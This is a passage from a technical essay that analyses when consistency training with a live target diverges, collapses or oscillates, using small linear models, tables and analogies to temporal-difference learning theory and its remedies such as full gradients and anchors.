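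| Step | Perturbed ($a=1$, $b=2$) | Clean | Loss | Perturbed ($a=2$, $b=1$) | Clean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.605 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 5.19 | 3.36 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 117 | 235 | 6,890 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | $10^{-10}$ |

In the first case, the target moves twice as fast as the perturbed answer being trained to match it. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the factor exceeds 1 for every positive $\eta$. In the second case, the loss curve looks excellent, but the model collapses to having no preference between the two options.

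For a positive $b$, the answers grow whenever $a$ lies between 0 and $b$, that is, when the cue weakens the model's answer without reversing it. They shrink if the cue strengthens or reverses the answer. For example, $a = -1$ and $b = 2$ give a factor of 0.7. A step can also overshoot. With $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, the factor is $-1$, and the weight keeps alternating between 1 and $-1$. A smaller learning rate does help here, as it does with a fixed target.

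A real data set would contain a mixture. If half the pairs have $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and the other half have $a = 2$, $b = 1$, the average factor is 0.95, so the answers shrink. They grow only if more than two thirds of the pairs are of the first kind, where the cue weakens the answer. The threshold is above one half because the update multiplies each error by $a$, so prompts whose answers respond more strongly to the weight have more influence.

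The full gradient, without a stop-gradient, gives a factor of $1 - \eta(a-b)^2 = 0.9$ in both cases, so both answers converge to 0.

### The same updates with probabilities

Log-odds have no upper limit, whereas the losses that compare a language model's outputs usually work on probabilities. Let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and let the loss be the KL divergence averaged over the target's distribution. The live update becomes

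$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,a\,\big(\sigma(b\theta) - \sigma(a\theta)\big).$$

The weight moves in the same direction as before, but the steps get smaller as both probabilities approach 1. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the probability of the right answer starts at 0.73 on the perturbed prompt and 0.88 on the clean one. These rise to 0.90 and 0.99 after 100 steps, and to 0.99 and 0.9999 after 1,000. The loss rises from 0.067 to about 0.08, then falls to 0.01.

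The unlimited growth in log-odds therefore appears as rising confidence, and someone who saw only the later part of the loss curve would take this for successful training. But the update raises confidence whether or not the answer is right. If the weight starts at $-1$, so that the model favours the wrong answer, the same steps make it just as sure of that answer.

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the probabilities start at 0.88 and 0.73. After 100 steps, shrinkage has brought both to about 0.50, so the model is nearly indifferent.

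### When the cue has a weight of its own

The two-weight model from the previous section adds a weight $\phi$ that responds only to the cue, so $f(\tilde x) = a\theta + c\phi$. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 2$, training on a live target now converges. Each step multiplies the gap between the two answers by 0.7, and both answers approach 2.67.

The strength of the cue's own weight decides this. A step changes the gap by a factor of $1 + \eta(1 - c^2)$:

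- With $c = 0.5$, the factor is 1.075 and the answers still run away.
- With $c = 1$, the gap stays at 1 forever. Both answers rise by 0.2 a step while the loss stays at 0.5, which is drift in its purest form.
- With $c = 2$, enough of the correction goes into $\phi$ for the perturbed answer to catch up with its target.

Even when the answers meet, the loss doesn't determine where, because it is zero for any pair of weights with $\theta = c\phi$. Training stops at whichever of these pairs it reaches.

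### Two questions that chase each other

Circling needs at least two weights and two pairs of prompts. Call the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and suppose the log-odds of the right answer are as follows:

- On question 1, $\theta_1$ for the perturbed prompt and $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ for the clean one.
- On question 2, $\theta_2$ for the perturbed prompt and $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ for the clean one.

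On question 1 the target differs from the prediction by $-\theta_2$, and only $\theta_1$ affects the prediction. On question 2 the difference is $\theta_1$, and only $\theta_2$ affects the prediction. Summed over both pairs, the live update is

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 - \eta\,\theta_2, \qquad \theta_2 \leftarrow \theta_2 + \eta\,\theta_1.$$

Each correction shifts the other question's target. Starting from $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, with $\eta = 0.1$:

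| Step | Question 1, perturbed | Question 1, clean | Question 2, perturbed | Question 2, clean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.11 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.59 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −1.12 | −0.06 | −1.23 | 0.69 |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.23 | −1.26 | −1.30 | 0.80 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.36 | 0.94 |

The matrix that takes one pair of weights to the next has eigenvalues $1 \pm i\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, their imaginary part turns the point $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ by 5.7 degrees around the origin at each step. Their magnitude, $\sqrt{1+\eta^2} \approx 1.005$, also moves the point outward by half a percent. A full turn takes 63 steps and leaves the point 37% further from the origin. With $\eta = 0.01$, a full turn takes 628 steps and adds only about 3%.

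The loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, half the squared distance from the origin, so it does not oscillate. It rises by 1% per step at $\eta = 0.1$ and by 0.01% at $\eta = 0.01$, which would look flat on most plots. Meanwhile, the model alternates between favouring the right answer and favouring the wrong one.

This example's behavior is easy to change because the two updates push exactly sideways and nothing pulls the answers inward. If each perturbed prompt also has its own cue weight, with $c = 0.5$, the gaps shrink by about 2% a step, and the answers spiral in and settle.

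### Why no objective explains the circling

A gradient step moves downhill on some loss surface $J(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. The circling update cannot be a gradient step on any such surface. If it were, then in the limit of small steps, the loss would fall all the way around the circle and yet return to its starting value, which is impossible.

Differentiating $J$ by $\theta_1$ and then by $\theta_2$ must give the same result as the reverse order, so an update direction $(g_1, g_2) = -\nabla J$ must satisfy $\partial g_1/\partial\theta_2 = \partial g_2/\partial\theta_1$. In the example the direction is $(-\theta_2, \theta_1)$, so these derivatives are $-1$ and $1$, and the direction is not $-\nabla J$ for any $J$. With more weights, the matrix of all such derivatives must be symmetric. A semi-gradient need not satisfy this condition, because it differentiates only one side of the comparison.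 Asadi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no function of a single set of weights has the TD update as its gradient.

The qualification "in general" is needed because a model with only one weight always has such a surface. For $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the live update goes downhill on $J = -\tfrac12\theta^2$, but the loss is $+\tfrac12\theta^2$, so each step increases the loss. For $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the surface is $J = \theta^2$, which is twice the loss, so the update reduces the loss.

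### Divergence in reinforcement learning

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning converges if the values are linear in the weights, the agent updates states as often as it visits them, and the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule. They also showed that for any other way of sampling the states, the method diverges on some problem. The convergence proof requires a discount below 1, which a consistency loss doesn't have.

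Asadi and colleagues work through a two-state example that shows the mechanism. The states have estimated values $\theta$ and $2\theta$. The first always leads to the second, which ends the episode with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of $\theta$ is 0.

An update on the first state moves $\theta$ towards $2\gamma\theta$ by multiplying the weight by $1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\gamma > 1/2$. At $\gamma = 1$ this is the one-weight model with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the factor is again 1.1. An update on the second state moves $2\theta$ towards $2\gamma(1-\epsilon)\theta$, which is always closer to zero.

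The outcome then depends on how often each state gets an update. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula of Asadi and colleagues implies that the estimates diverge if more than 31% of the updates go to the first state. An agent that starts in the first state and follows the chain passes through it once and then spends an average of ten steps in the second. The first state therefore gets 9% of the updates, and the estimates converge. Updating both states equally often would make them diverge.

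*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) shows that more weights don't always solve the problem. In its usual textbook form, the paper's counterexample has seven states and eight weights, enough to give each state any value independently of the others. The first six states have values $2\theta_i + \theta_8$, for $i$ from 1 to 6, and the seventh has value $\theta_7 + 2\theta_8$. The rewards are again zero, and the discount is 0.99. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state, so that state supplies the target for all seven, but the updates cover all the states equally.

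The weights usually start at 1, except for $\theta_7$, which starts at 10. The first six values are then 3, and their target is $0.99 \times 12 = 11.88$. One averaged update over all the states, with $\eta = 0.01$, raises the six values to 3.13 and the target to 12.03. The gap widens from 8.88 to 8.90 and keeps widening. No positive learning rate prevents this divergence, which occurs even without sampling noise.

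The example closely resembles the two-weight model. If we set the discount to 1, each of the six states corresponds to a perturbed prompt with $a = 1$ and its own cue weight with $c = 2$, paired with a clean prompt with $b = 2$. With one such pair, the live target converged. With $n$ pairs, all $n$ corrections add to the shared weight, but each cue weight receives only the correction from its own pair. If the gaps start equal and the update sums over the pairs, each step multiplies every gap by $1 + \eta(n - 4)$, so the gaps shrink for three pairs and grow for six.

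The result changes again if all the perturbed prompts share a *single* cue weight. Every correction then also moves that weight in a direction that helps all the prompts, and the gaps shrink for any $n$ if the learning rate is small enough. For consistency training, this suggests that a live target is safer when the model can learn something general, such as giving less weight to users' opinions, than when it has to correct each question separately. This inference is from a linear model with a few weights, though, and real networks surely learn both general and question-specific corrections.

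Updating states in the right proportions is guaranteed to prevent divergence only in linear models. In the journal version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct a nonlinear example with three states and one weight. As the weight grows, the three values trace an outward spiral. The TD target is the current set of values, rotated and moved slightly inward. But the point on the spiral closest to this target is further out than the current one, so the weight keeps growing and the values oscillate more and more widely. They call the example "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether ordinary neural networks can behave this way.

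Later researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *TD Convergence* reports that divergence is rare even with complicated models, but *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes most semi-gradient methods as prone to divergence when the model is nonlinear or the data are off-policy. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) still lists the lack of global convergence guarantees for problems too large for a table among the field's weaknesses.

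I would put limited weight on reinforcement learning's good practical record when judging consistency training. Successful reinforcement-learning systems have rewards and a discount, and many also use a delayed target. A consistency loss alone, with targets from the current model, has none of these.

### The deadly triad, applied to prompts

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the dangerous combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. Consistency training with a live target has a version of each, although its match to off-policy data is loose.

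*Bootstrapping* means building targets from the model's own current estimates. A live consistency target consists only of the model's output, without the real reward that a temporal-difference (TD) target includes. Fixing the target removes the feedback, because updates to the model no longer change what it is trained to match.

*Function approximation* means that one set of weights produces the answers for many inputs. If a model instead stored its answer to each prompt in a separate row of a table, a live update would change only the perturbed prompt's row. The clean answer would not change, so each step would multiply the gap by $1 - \eta$, and live and fixed targets would give identical results. Nobody can build a language model this way, and shared weights are also why training on some prompts improves the answers to others.

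*Off-policy data* updates states in different proportions from those in which the policy under study visits them. When the proportions match, a state that serves as a target soon gets an update of its own, which limits the growth in the two-state example. In consistency training, the clean prompts supply targets but never get an update of their own, which is close to the most extreme mismatch possible.

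A developer could balance this by also pulling each clean answer towards the perturbed one. In the one-weight model with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the usual update adds 0.1 to the factor and the reverse update subtracts 0.2, so the factor is $1 + 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.9$. This stops the growth, but only because the two updates add up to the full gradient, which pulls both answers to zero.

The analogy with TD learning is loose because no policy moves from a perturbed prompt to a clean one and onward. There are therefore no natural visiting frequencies to restore, and the theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy has no counterpart here. In on-policy consistency training, "on-policy" means that the current model writes the responses. The clean prompts still only supply targets, so sampling fresh text from the current model would not make a live target safe in the sense of TD theory.

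Training can converge even when all three ingredients are present, as it does in the two-weight model with $c = 2$.

### Following the full gradient instead

Baird's remedy was to differentiate through the target as well. His *residual gradient* method uses the true gradient of the squared difference, or residual, between prediction and target. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning*, it converges to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with nonlinear models and off-policy data. In the circling example, it moves the weights straight towards the origin, multiplying them by 0.9 at each step.

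The cost is that the target gives way too. The two-weight model shows how much, starting from a perturbed answer of 1 and a clean answer of 2:

| Update | Final $\theta$ | Final $\phi$ | Perturbed answer | Clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 1.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Live target, semi-gradient | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Live target, full gradient | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
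| Average of the two live updates | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The full gradient makes the answers agree by compromise, and it does the same to values in reinforcement learning. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to B, which always gives a reward of 1, or to C, which always gives a reward of 0. The correct values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If the method takes the full gradient of each sampled error, it settles on ¾ for B and ¼ for C. The correct values give an error of ½ on leaving A and none afterwards, for a total squared error of ¼. The wrong values give an error of ¼ at each of the two steps, for a total of only ⅛.

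Drawing two independent next states for each update avoids the bias in this example, but an agent in the real world usually sees only one. Consistency training doesn't have this difficulty, because each perturbed prompt has a known clean partner. In reinforcement learning, training on the full gradient is also usually slower than training on the semi-gradient, because neighbouring states tend to have similar gradients and subtracting one from the other leaves only a small update.

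Baird also proposed residual algorithms, which take a weighted average of the two updates. In the last row of the table, averaging them equally gives the ideal result, with the clean answer unchanged and the perturbed answer raised to match it. This works because the change in $\theta$ cancels exactly when the full gradient's share is $a/b$, which happens to be one half in this example. In a large network, that ratio would differ across weights and prompts, so no single setting could cancel every change. Without a cue weight, the same average gives a factor of exactly 1, so neither answer moves.

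Predictions may be wrong even when they differ little or not at all from their targets. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant $C$ to every correct value makes the prediction and its target differ by only $(1-\gamma)C$. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, values that are all wrong by 100 differ from their targets by only 1. With $\gamma = 1$, as in a consistency loss, they don't differ at all.

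## The condition for convergence, and what a consistency loss lacks

In the one-weight model with a live target, the answers grow when changing the weight moves the clean answer more than the perturbed one. Asadi and colleagues prove a general form of this comparison for any number of weights and several kinds of loss.

Their function $H(\theta', \theta)$ is the loss with the target copy's weights and the trained weights kept separate. The theorem compares two properties of its gradient in $\theta$:

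- $F_{\text{target}}$ is the most that this gradient can change when $\theta'$ moves by one unit.
- $F_{\text{model}}$ is the smallest curvature of the loss in the trained weights. It measures how fast the slope steepens as $\theta$ moves, in whichever direction it steepens least.

If $F_{\text{target}} < F_{\text{model}}$ and the learning rate is low enough, training converges to a single fixed point from any starting point, whether the target copy is updated to match the model after every gradient step or only after many. The condition also requires $F_{\text{model}}$ to be positive, a property called *strong convexity*.

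In the one-weight model, the gradient is $a(a\theta - b\theta')$, so $F_{\text{target}} = |ab|$ and $F_{\text{model}} = a^2$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, $F_{\text{target}} = 2$ and $F_{\text{model}} = 4$, and training converges. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, $F_{\text{target}} = 2$ and $F_{\text{model}} = 1$, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence, and the answers grow.

The proof is easiest to follow if each round of training finds the best fit exactly. The *target map* is the function from the target copy's weights to the weights that best fit its targets. In the one-weight model, the best fit satisfies $a\theta = b\theta'$, so the map multiplies the weight by $b/a$. A map is a *contraction* if it brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor, and repeating it always leads to one fixed point. Asadi and colleagues show that each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point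 by at most $F_{\text{target}}/F_{\text{model}}$.

For a linear model with many weights, let $a$ and $b$ be vectors with one entry per weight, so that $f_\theta(\tilde x) = a\cdot\theta$ and $f_{\theta'}(x) = b\cdot\theta'$. Each pair of prompts has its own $a$ and $b$. The gradient of the squared loss is then

$$M_{\text{model}}\,\theta - M_{\text{target}}\,\theta', \qquad M_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad M_{\text{target}} = \mathbb{E}[ab^\top],$$

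and the target map is the matrix $M_{\text{model}}^{-1}M_{\text{target}}$. Repeated exact fits converge from every start if and only if the *spectral radius* of this matrix, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the circling example the eigenvalues are $1 \pm i$, with magnitude 1.41. Each exact fit would turn the weights by 45 degrees and push them 41% further out.

The spectral-radius test is exact only for complete fits. With $a = 1$ and $b = -3$, complete fits make the weight grow in size, from 1 to $-3$ to 9, but gradient steps with $\eta = 0.1$ shrink it toward zero by multiplying it by 0.6 each time.

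*The Teacher Is Already Inside* (2026) proves a case of growth for language models. It studies looped models, which pass a text through the same layers several times, and uses a teacher that exaggerates the difference between an early pass and the last one:

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} = (1+w)\log \pi_{\text{last}} - w \log \pi_{\text{early}} + \text{const}.$$

If the developer recomputes the teacher from the newly trained model after each round, the difference from the early pass grows by a factor of $1+w$ per round. With $w = 0.5$, the difference is 58 times as large after ten rounds, and the model eventually puts nearly all its probability on one token. Freezing the teacher removes this feedback. The proof assumes that the model matches the teacher exactly in each round and that the early pass does not change.

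### The same ratio elsewhere

Researchers have found similar conditions in settings that look quite different. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the new data, the data shift again.

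They assume that moving the weights by one unit shifts the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$. The measure of this shift is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let $m$ be the curvature of the loss, and let $\beta$ bound how fast its gradient changes with the weights or the data. Retraining then converges if

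$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{m} < 1.$$

Self-targets fit this description, with the target copy's answers as the data. For $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ we have $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\beta = m = 1$, so the ratio is again 2.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is violated. Suppose the loss is $y\theta$, where the weight $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the previous model, with weight $\theta'$, produces the data $y = \varepsilon\theta'$. This loss is convex but has no curvature, so the best response is always the end of the interval with the opposite sign to $\theta'$. The weight therefore alternates between $1$ and $-1$ for any positive $\varepsilon$, however small.

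In another example, the data jump from 1 to 0 as $\theta$ passes ½, so no stable model exists and retraining alternates forever. Targets that record only a model's most likely answer can jump in a similar way when two answers are nearly tied.

Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) prove a convergence result for neural networks that learn their own features in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*. Their networks have two layers and are so wide that a probability distribution over neurons can replace the list of weights. Training includes random noise of strength $\tau$ and a quadratic penalty on the weights. With a fixed target, it converges at a rate of at least $\rho\tau$, where $\rho$ depends on the shape of the loss. With a live target, it converges when $\rho\tau > L_p$, where $L_p$ measures how strongly the objective responds to the target copy. The target map then contracts by a factor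 of $L_p/(\rho\tau)$.

Sampling noise does not change the form of the condition much. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (Van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) assumes that one step with a frozen target multiplies distances between weights by at most $q$, and that moving the target copy by one unit moves the result by at most $\ell$. Without noise, training converges if $\ell < 1 - q$. For $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, $q = 0.6$ and $\ell = 0.2$, which add up to the factor of 0.8 in the earlier table. For $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, they are 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to 1.1, so the condition fails. Sampling noise makes both numbers somewhat larger, and the weights then settle in a region around the fixed point instead of on it.

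| Work | Must be smaller | Must be larger | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | $F_{\text{target}}$ | $F_{\text{model}}$ | Strongly convex loss, no sampling noise |
| Perdomo and colleagues | $\varepsilon$ | $m/\beta$ | Strongly convex, smooth loss; data that shift gradually with the weights |
| Settai and colleagues | $L_p$ | $\rho\tau$ | Infinitely wide two-layer network, added noise and a weight penalty, continuous time |
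| Van der Werf and colleagues | $\ell$ | $1-q$ | Contraction towards any frozen target; independent samples |

### No reward and no discount

A TD target includes a reward, which brings in information from outside the model, and a discount, which shrinks an error shared by all the values a little in every round until repeated training removes it. A consistency target has neither, so it passes on the whole error.

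With a live target, the constant answer is therefore only one of many fixed points. Every *invariant* model, one that gives the same answer to both prompts of each pair, is also a fixed point, whether or not its answers are right.

The theorem of Asadi and colleagues guarantees a *single* fixed point, so its condition must fail whenever two different invariant models exist. In a linear model, $\theta = 0$ is always invariant, so if the condition holds, training must end there, as it does for $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. For a live consistency loss with nothing added, the theorem therefore either gives no guarantee or, in a linear model, guarantees collapse.

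Training can still converge outside the theorem, but the limit depends on the start. In the two-weight model with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 2$, every update moves the weights along the same line, and training stops where that line meets $\theta = 2\phi$:

| Starting $\theta$ | Starting $\phi$ | Perturbed answer at start | Clean answer at start | Both answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.33 |
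| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3.33 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2.67 |

The first three runs start with the same clean answer, but a larger initial bias leaves the final answer further from it. In the last run, training strengthens a wrong answer.

Average-reward problems are a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. In these problems, an agent maximises its long-run reward per step without discounting later rewards. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the function that turns one set of values into the next set of targets is then not a contraction under any measure of distance. Adding a constant to every correct value gives another solution.

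*Asymptotic and Finite Sample Analysis of Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximations with Markovian Noise* (2024) proves that TD learning still converges in this setting when a table stores the values, but the limit may depend on the agent's random path, so two runs of the same program can end with different values. Tian and colleagues restore a unique limit by requiring the average value over the states the agent visits to be zero.

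The ambiguity does little harm to an agent, because its choices depend on differences between values. It matters much more for prompts, where the undetermined constant is the model's answer. No path leads from one question to another, so each pair can have its own constant.

### When the answers cannot grow

A linear model with a live target can't grow without limit if its clean outputs are, on average, no larger than its perturbed ones. To see why, consider how one small step changes the squared length of the weight vector. Since $f_\theta(\tilde x) = a\cdot\theta$,

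$$\Delta\,\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta(\tilde x)\,(f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(\tilde x))\big].$$

For any two numbers, $u(v-u) = \tfrac12(v^2-u^2) - \tfrac12(u-v)^2$. With $u$ as the perturbed output and $v$ as the clean one, this gives

$$\Delta\,\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \approx \eta\Big[\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E} f_\theta(x)^2 - \mathbb{E} f_\theta(\tilde x)^2\big) - L(\theta)\Big].$$

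The loss $L$ is never negative, so if the mean square of the clean outputs is no larger than that of the perturbed outputs for *every* $\theta$, the norm of the weights decreases until the loss reaches zero. A learning rate below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $M_{\text{model}}$ is small enough for this to hold exactly.

The same condition rules out endless circling. Subtracting an invariant model's weights from $\theta$ leaves the update unchanged, so the calculation also applies to the distance from that model. Training therefore never increases the distance to any invariant model and must converge to one of them.

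The examples fit the formula. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\theta = 1$, the bracket is $\tfrac12(4-1) - 0.5 = 1$, and the weight grows. In the circling example, with both pairs summed as before, the bracket is $\tfrac12(2-1) - 0.5 = 0$. This explains why small steps move the weights around the circle without moving them outward.

On-policy TD learning meets the condition automatically. The next states have the same distribution as the current ones, so their values have the same mean square, and the discount adds a margin. A consistency loss uses clean and perturbed prompts, which are different sets of text, and nothing makes their outputs equally large. If an opinion added to the prompt makes the model less certain, the clean outputs are larger than the perturbed ones, which violates the condition. Even a discount of 0.99 would allow the mean square of the clean outputs to be only 2% larger.

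The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The answers of the two-weight model with $c = 2$ converge even though the model violates the condition whenever $\phi = 0$, because the clean answer is then twice the perturbed one. In a real network, an engineer cannot check every direction in weight space but can compare the two mean squares at the current weights.

### Using each pair in both directions

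Another way to prevent growth is to let each prompt serve in turn as the target for the other, which amounts to following the full gradient. In a linear model with the squared loss, the two updates add up to

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[a\,(b-a)\cdot\theta + b\,(a-b)\cdot\theta\big] = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)\,(a-b)\cdot\theta\big] = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Small enough steps therefore always lower the loss, and the answers can no longer run away or go round in circles.

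*Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (Ollivier, 2018) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. A chain of states is *reversible* if, in the long run, the agent moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back. TD learning on such a chain is gradient descent on a fixed objective, even with a nonlinear model and no discount. With no discount, the objective is the average squared difference between the errors in the value estimates of neighbouring states.

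A symmetric consistency loss is the simplest case. The agent moves back and forth between a clean prompt and its perturbed version and never receives a reward, so the correct values can all be zero and the objective is the consistency loss itself. Ollivier notes that adding a constant to all the values leaves the objective unchanged, so symmetry does not determine which shared answer the two prompts converge to.

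Results for chains that are only partly reversible offer little help here because they depend on the discount. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie, 2025) considers the ratio of each transition's probability to that of its reverse. If this ratio differs between the training data and the policy under study by at most a factor of $C$, training converges for $\gamma < 2/(C+1)$. With $C = 3$ the discount must be below 0.5, and with $\gamma = 1$ no value of $C$ is small enough. For nonlinear models, *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) derives a bound containing the factor $1-\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps the target looks ahead. This factor is zero when $\gamma = 1$.

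The price of symmetry is the same as for the full gradient: each update also pulls the clean answer towards the perturbed one.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, measured this drawback in image classifiers. They trained networks to give similar internal representations to an image and to a version altered to fool the network. They split the symmetric loss into two halves. One, which they call purification, moves the altered image's representation towards the clean one, and the other, which they call corruption, moves the clean image's representation towards the altered one. With the symmetric loss, more than 40% of the weights received gradients that opposed those from the classification loss. This conflict was strong when they trained on the corruption half alone, and training on the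 purification half eased it.

For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100, removing the corruption half with a stop-gradient raised accuracy on clean images from 62.4% to 67.0% and barely changed accuracy under attack, which went from 22.5% to 22.3%. These runs used separate normalisation layers for clean and altered images. With shared layers, the stop-gradient slightly lowered both accuracies for the same network on CIFAR-10. Waseda and colleagues also trained on the true labels throughout, so their one-sided loss was never the only thing keeping the answers from drifting.

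### Adding an anchor

An *anchor* ties the model to something outside its current outputs. The simplest is a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$ on distance from the starting weights, which adds $\lambda(\theta-\theta_0)$ to the gradient. It adds $\lambda$ to $F_{\text{model}}$ and leaves $F_{\text{target}}$ as it was. In the growing one-weight example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the condition becomes $2 < 1 + \lambda$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 1. The live update is

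$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\theta - \lambda(\theta - \theta_0)\big],$$

and setting the bracket to zero gives the limit $\theta = \lambda\theta_0/(\lambda-1)$. For $\theta_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$:

| $\lambda$ | Distance to the fixed point, per step | Final perturbed answer | Final clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.05 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 1 | No fixed point | Rises by 0.1 per step | Rises by 0.2 per step |
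| 1.1 | × 0.99 | 11 | 22 |
| 2 | × 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | × 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | × 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.22 |

An anchor just above the threshold makes training converge, but to a point far from the start. A strong anchor keeps the weight near 1. In all of these runs, the gap between the two answers ends up larger than its initial value of 1. The anchor stops the growth but doesn't make the model more consistent, because that isn't possible with a single weight.

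In the two-weight model with $c = 2$, which can correct the bias, both answers converge to 2.67 when there is no anchor.

| Anchor | $\lambda$ | Final perturbed answer | Final clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.1 | 2.61 | 2.65 |
| Starting weights | 1 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Starting weights | 3 | 1.83 | 2.33 |
| Zero (ordinary weight decay) | Any positive value | 0 | 0 |
| Starting clean answer | Any positive value | 2.00 | 2.00 |

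Tying the weights to their starting values reduces the drift of the clean answer but leaves some of the bias. Tying the *clean answer* to its starting value, with the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x))^2$, gives the ideal result. This penalty has no gradient with respect to $\phi$, so $\phi$ keeps moving until the gap has closed. With a weaker cue weight, the penalty needs a minimum strength ($\lambda > 0.19$ for $c = 0.5$), but the limit is still exact.

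Weight decay, the most common penalty, leads to collapse when used with a live consistency loss. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the two answers first come together and then both halve about every 700 steps, while the consistency loss stays near zero. Penalising the weights of a LoRA adapter instead pulls the model towards its starting point, because setting those weights to zero recovers the starting model.

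Most of the theory of anchors in reinforcement learning concerns penalties that pull the weights towards zero. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) prove in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that such a penalty, together with a slowly moving target copy, makes several linear methods converge that would otherwise diverge. They also keep the weights inside a large ball and require the model's input features to be small enough. The weights converge to the solution of $(A + \lambda I)\theta = r_0$, where $A = M_{\text{model}} - M_{\text{target}}$ and the vector $r_0$ comes from the rewards. A consistency loss has no rewards, so $r_0 = 0$ and the solution is $\theta = 0$. An anchor to the starting weights replaces $r_0$ with $\lambda\theta_0$, which for one weight gives the formula above.

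The result of Settai and colleagues has the same implication. If their two-layer tanh network has no reward and a discount $\gamma$ of 1, a network that outputs zero for every input satisfies the fixed-point condition, and no other fixed point exists when $\rho\tau > L_p$. Their bound on the error from the penalty also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which becomes infinite at $\gamma = 1$.

*The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (Manek and Kolter, 2022) shows that penalties can fail even when there are rewards. In an example with three states, $A + \lambda I$ has no inverse at $\lambda \approx 0.063$, and the error grows without bound as $\lambda$ approaches that value. The threshold at $\lambda = 1$ in the one-weight model is a simple case of this. In another example, no value of $\lambda$ gives a lower error than predicting zero everywhere, and the error bound of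 Zhang, Yao and Whiteson is about 2,000 times the error of predicting zero. Manek and Kolter found similar failures with a neural network.

Training can still be unstable even when each round fits its targets completely. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) argues that a penalty that shrinks as the data grow does not remove the instability, while a constant penalty adds a bias that every round amplifies.

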